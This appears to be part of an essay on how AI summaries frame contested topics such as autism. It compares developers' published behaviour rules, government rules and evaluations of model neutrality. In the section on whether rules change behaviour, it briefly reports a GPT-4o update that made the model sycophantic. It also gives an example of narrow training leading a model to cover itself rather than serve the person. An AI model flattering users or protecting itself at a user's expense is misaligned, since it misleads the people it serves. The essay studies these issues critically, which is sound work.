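For factual claims, the number of texts matters much less than the evidence they provide. We can't learn how often autism causes grief from four newspaper stories about grieving parents. Credentials matter here when they indicate that someone knows the evidence. For evaluative claims, neither the number of texts nor medical credentials should decide the outcome. A summary usually doesn't need to discuss word choice separately, unless people disagree about the wording itself.

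One sentence can contain all three types of claim. "Autism impairs social communication" reports that autistic people have difficulty communicating, implies that the fault lies with them, and uses a word that some of them reject. A summary can report the difficulty as a fact, attribute the judgment to the clinicians, and use "impairs" only in quotations. The mother's statement that autism "took" her son is good evidence of her grief, but not of what happened to him.

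### Three summaries of the ten texts

A consensus-only summary could be very short:

> Autism involves persistent deficits in social communication. Clinicians recommend structured social-skills training.

This is close to the official definition and would be a reasonable answer for someone who wants to know how clinicians describe autism. But it is a poor summary of the ten texts, because it leaves out seven of them and states as fact the clinicians' judgment that a difference is a deficit.

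Naming the dissent helps a little:

> Autism involves persistent deficits in social communication, and clinicians recommend social-skills training. One autistic adult disagrees and says that non-autistic people are also hard to read.

The summary now includes the essayist's view, but as an exception. "Disagrees" also wrongly suggests that the essayist denies having any difficulty. "One autistic adult" is accurate for these ten texts but could lead readers to think that nobody else holds the view.

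A version that treats each type of claim differently takes 99 words:

> These texts mostly describe trouble communicating, but they disagree about who has it. The three clinical texts attribute it to what they describe as the autistic patient's social deficits, and recommend social-skills training. An autistic adult writes that the difficulty is mutual, because colleagues are hard to read too, and objects that nobody sends those colleagues on a course. The other six texts are newspaper stories, four about parents grieving for a child they feel they have lost and two about a child who turns out to have a hidden talent. The stories don't show how common either situation is.

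The essay gets 25 words, about a quarter of the summary, because stating both its factual claim and its complaint takes that many. The four stories about grief get only 12 because they are much the same. This version still isn't entirely neutral. Opening with "whose trouble it is" presents the clinical description as one side of a dispute, which some clinicians would object to.

The summary also leaves open whether the essayist is right that the difficulty is mutual, because the ten texts don't settle this. A system that can search could add, "Outside these texts, experiments on whether the misunderstanding is mutual have had mixed results." The words "Outside these texts" matter because the user asked for a summary of particular texts and should be able to tell what the system has added.

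### What changes for different readers

The same material could open differently for three people with different tasks:

| Reader and task | Possible opening |
|---|---|
| A parent choosing support for a child | "Three clinical texts recommend social-skills training, while an autistic adult objects that only one side has to learn." |
| A clinician reviewing patient information | "Three clinical texts describe deficits in the patient, while an autistic adult describes a mutual difficulty." |
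| An autistic employee preparing to talk to a manager | "An autistic adult objects that non-autistic colleagues are hard to read too, but nobody sends them on a course." |

After the opening, the parent's version should include any evidence the system can find that the training works. It can mention the newspaper stories about grief, which the parent may recognize, without presenting the child as lost. The clinician's version should keep diagnostic terms exact, because a paraphrase could change their meaning. The employee's version should still include the clinical account, since the manager may raise it.

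All three versions should contain the same facts. If the parent reads that training works and the employee reads that it doesn't, the system is fitting its answer to each reader's presumed preferences.

The task is a better guide than the reader's identity. An autistic reader might want the diagnostic criteria, disagree with the essayist or prefer "person with autism". Wu and Bodhwani warn that a group label is weak evidence of what people in the group think, and that mentioning one can trigger exaggerated associations in a model. A system that gave every autistic user the essayist's view first would stereotype them, even if the intent was good.

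### The cost in length

Attribution itself adds few words to a summary. "Autism is a social deficit" has five words, and "Clinicians describe autism as a social deficit" has seven. The third version is about eight times as long as the first mostly because it reports views that the first left out.

Settled facts don't need attribution. "Scientists say that vaccines don't cause autism" is longer than "Vaccines don't cause autism" and may suggest that other well-informed people disagree. Reserving attribution for claims that well-informed people dispute reduces the risk of false balance.

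A one-sentence summary can report the disagreement in 15 words instead of choosing a side: "The texts disagree about whether communication problems come from autistic people or from both sides." The objection is still partly right, because a summary this short can't include the newspaper stories or explain anyone's reasons.

Developers may find longer answers easier to get. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, training that makes models more helpful also tends to make their answers longer, with one answer combining information that, before that training, the model would have spread over several.

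### Who decides what is reasonable

A deeper objection is that deciding which views are reasonable is itself a framing choice. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, prefers the rule he drafted in 2002, which required articles to represent all sides fairly and not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". Wikipedia's current policy is to include significant views found in reliable sources and give them proportionate space. That change gives a lot of power to whoever decides which sources are reliable.

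The objection is correct, but the 2002 rule has the same problem, because someone still has to decide how many sides there are and which differences between them matter. Refusing to imply that any side is correct would also mislead readers about vaccines, because the evidence favours one side.

Framing choices are unavoidable, but some are easier to defend than others. Critics can check the evidence behind a summary's factual claims. For evaluative claims, the test should include how much support a view has among the people the question affects. Autistic people, for example, are a small share of the population, so a view could be common among them and still not be held by "significant swaths" of the public.

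Summaries shouldn't be limited to views that have support among affected people, either. A summary of a debate about hiring may need to report that some employers don't want autistic staff, because that view affects what happens to applicants. It can attribute the view without endorsing it. A summary of what autism is doesn't need to mention that view.

Wu and Bodhwani recommend that people who build tests of Overton pluralism record who proposed each view, who judged it reasonable, and where the judges disagreed. A summary has no room for all of that, but it could link to a short note on which views it left out and why. Readers who disagree with the selection would then at least know which views to look up.

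## What developers and governments ask of models

In practice, the companies that build the models make most of the decisions about which views count as reasonable. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both documents cover tasks as different as coding and poetry, so applying them to a summary about autism or ME/CFS takes some interpretation. Governments have also started to intervene, through purchasing rules in the United States and court rulings in Germany.

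### OpenAI's Model Spec

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks the model to answer factual questions by emphasizing the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, the model should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, though it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. When a topic has several significant perspectives, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

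This is close to Wikipedia's principle of due weight, and it gives a clear answer on vaccines and autism, where expert opinion and the evidence agree. It is less helpful when they conflict. In 1972, for example, the view of homosexuality accepted among psychiatrists conflicted with Hooker's study. The rule doesn't specify which should count for more, or whose acceptance matters. On exercise therapy in 2015, a summary based on what NICE accepted would have been quite different from one based on what patients accepted.

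Under the Spec, the model should avoid subjective terms on controversial topics unless it is quoting or citing someone. That favours "clinicians describe deficits" over "autistic people have deficits", but only if the model treats "deficit" as subjective. The small models that Rizvi and colleagues tested did not flag it.

OpenAI also prohibits the model from steering users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", which is nearly Entman's definition of framing. But the prohibition applies when the model is pursuing an agenda of its own. A summary might leave out the autistic adult's essay without any agenda, because four newspaper stories repeated one another. The explicit warning against stigmatization appears in guidance on supporting users who discuss mental health, so it doesn't clearly cover a user who pastes in a doctor's hostile note about someone else.

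Users can ask for a particular perspective, such as the essayist's account of autism. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also set a perspective, and the Spec acknowledges that their users may not know this. A clinic that sells social-skills training could therefore offer a summarizer that always takes the clinical view. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where outside customization must not introduce omissions that would make it harder for people to form informed opinions.

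OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list smaller updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and on 29 October 2026 the company reorganized the Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity is still a default. Users can explicitly request a perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. Under this rule, a model shouldn't treat the question "What treatments work for autism?" as a request to describe autism as an illness.

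*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version also adds guidance on using past chats and memories to understand what people want. This could have the opposite effect. If ChatGPT remembers that a user is autistic, it could treat that as useful context or use it to guess which account of autism the user would like.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who compared the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec with the old one, found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example about a disputed illness, which is a difficult case, would probably be more useful than another statement in favour of objectivity.

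### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to relying on rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information where people genuinely disagree, to use neutral terms instead of loaded ones, and to be able to make the best case for a position when asked.

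Under the most distinctive passage on this subject, Claude should be calibrated, meaning as confident as evidence and sound reasoning justify, even when this puts it in tension with official scientific or government bodies. A model that followed this could accurately describe the CDC's page on vaccines and autism and still say that the evidence doesn't support it.

A model allowed to disagree with an official body may do so when that body is right. This risk depends on how well the model weighs evidence, which models often did poorly in the tests by Polzak and colleagues and by Pradhan and Goley. The passage also sets no threshold for how strong the contrary evidence must be. On a cautious reading, Claude would state the official position whenever it disagrees, so that readers can see the disagreement and check it.

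The preference for neutral terms leaves open who decides which terms are neutral. A developer could use surveys to choose between "autistic person" and "person with autism". "Deficit" is harder because the dispute is partly about whether the word is neutral.

Relying on judgment also makes it harder for outsiders to show that a summary broke the rules. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that judgment somewhat reduces predictability, transparency and ease of evaluation. If a summary of the ten texts left out the essay, a critic could argue that Claude had judged badly but would struggle to name a rule it had violated.

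### Google and xAI

Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app treated official positions in almost the opposite way. As of 2025, they ruled out medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus and could lead to bodily harm. This rule is sensible for vaccines, but for ME/CFS in 2015 its effect would have depended on what counted as harm. Patients warned one another against graded exercise therapy, and a doctor who believed in it might have considered that warning harmful.

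xAI, which makes the Grok models, has addressed the choice of sources more directly. In July 2025, its published system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved subjective claims. It also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

These instructions would reduce the influence of the six newspaper stories among the ten texts, which might well improve the summary. But clinicians and patients can also be biased, and singling out the media doesn't help a model weigh clinicians against patients. "All parties" has the same problem as equal coverage, because someone must decide how many parties there are.

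### The US order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

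The White House budget office issued guidance that December telling agencies to put the principles into their contracts, obtain documentation about the models, and give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Under the order, a developer that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

The order covers only federal purchases, but it may indirectly affect the chatbots most people use, because a company has little reason to train a separate model for the government if one model can satisfy both the government and its other customers.

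The principle of truthfulness is hard to object to, and acknowledging contradictory evidence would improve many of the summaries discussed so far. But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, and lists "unconscious bias" and "transgenderism" among the concepts it opposes. Researchers can test whether unconscious bias affects how doctors treat patients, so a summary of such a study is reporting evidence, whatever one thinks of the policies based on it. Many transgender people reject the word "transgenderism" because it makes being transgender sound like a belief system, so the order uses one side's term for an often stigmatized group while requiring neutrality.

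A developer could respond by attributing contested claims more carefully, which would be compatible with the order and good for readers. Or it could train its models to avoid the listed concepts, which would make summaries less complete without making them more neutral. The second is probably the easier way to avoid complaints from a customer, but I know of no published measurement of which response developers have chosen.

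### The German rulings on Google's summaries

In June 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled that Google is liable for false claims in its AI Overviews because they are the company's own words, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*. The judges did not accept that the summaries merely refer readers to sources, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Google muss für KI haften*. If the ruling holds, linking to a false summary's sources may be a weak defence.

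A court in Aachen later reached a similar result by a different legal route. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case. Searching for a doctor's name with the German word for a suspension from duties produced an AI answer about a criminal conviction that belonged to another former professor. On the day he learned of the answer, the doctor asked Google to delete it, and Google declined. A lawyer's letter also failed, so he went to court and won an injunction. The court held Google responsible as a *Störer*, a party that contributes to a violation without necessarily committing it.

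Both rulings concern false statements, and the Aachen case involved an identifiable person who could prove the mistake. Complaints about framing are rarely so clear. A summary that describes autism only as a set of deficits may contain no false sentence, and it makes no accusation against the autistic adult whose essay it ignored. Liability could even make framing more one-sided if companies decide that repeating a hospital's website is legally safer than reporting what patients say about the hospital. This is a guess about incentives, and neither court was asked to consider it.

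### Whether written rules change behaviour

OpenAI's own tests suggest that its newer models follow the Model Spec more closely than its older ones. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short test conversations with the help of models, covering 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7, and scores of 6 or higher counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

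Some of the improvement is real, but the Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older models, so the test partly grades them against rules that didn't exist yet. The highest-scoring model was also the grader. The test has fewer than three conversations per clause, too few to show how well a model follows the rules on objectivity in particular. Guo and Wolfe describe the results as a low-resolution view and note that the conversations are simple, everyday ones.

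Outside researchers have found larger problems. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models from six developers against those developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It also cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules prohibited this.

Developers have tested political even-handedness more thoroughly. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair take opposite political sides but ask for the same kind of help, such as an essay for or against a policy. A grading model then checks whether the two responses are equally thorough and willing. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, but two competitors scored higher than both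 Claude models, which makes blatant favouritism unlikely.

The method suits American party politics, which usually has two recognizable sides. It would be harder to apply to autism, where clinicians, parents and autistic adults disagree with one another and among themselves. A model could also pass by writing equally good essays for each side on request, but still follow one side's account when asked only for a summary.

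OpenAI's test of political bias, published in October 2025, comes closer to measuring framing. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with various political slants, and one of the five faults measured was covering one legitimate perspective at the expense of others. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. But it left web search out of the test because, it said, finding and selecting sources involves separate systems. Many summaries omit a patient's account because of which sources are found and selected, so the test would not detect those omissions.

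Good results on politics may not carry over to illness and disability. The constitution's approach depends partly on training in one area affecting others. Askell and colleagues write that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on Claude's understanding of who it is. In their example, a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person.

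Training may therefore spread in ways the developers didn't want, and some of it may not spread at all. A model trained to be fair about taxes and abortion might still be unfair to the autistic essayist. A developer could check by adapting the paired test to ask the model for a summary of a clinical text and a patient's essay of equal length, then measuring how much of each text's problem, cause, moral judgment and remedy the summary keeps. Repeating the test with the authors' names swapped would show whether the model was responding to the texts' content or to who wrote them.
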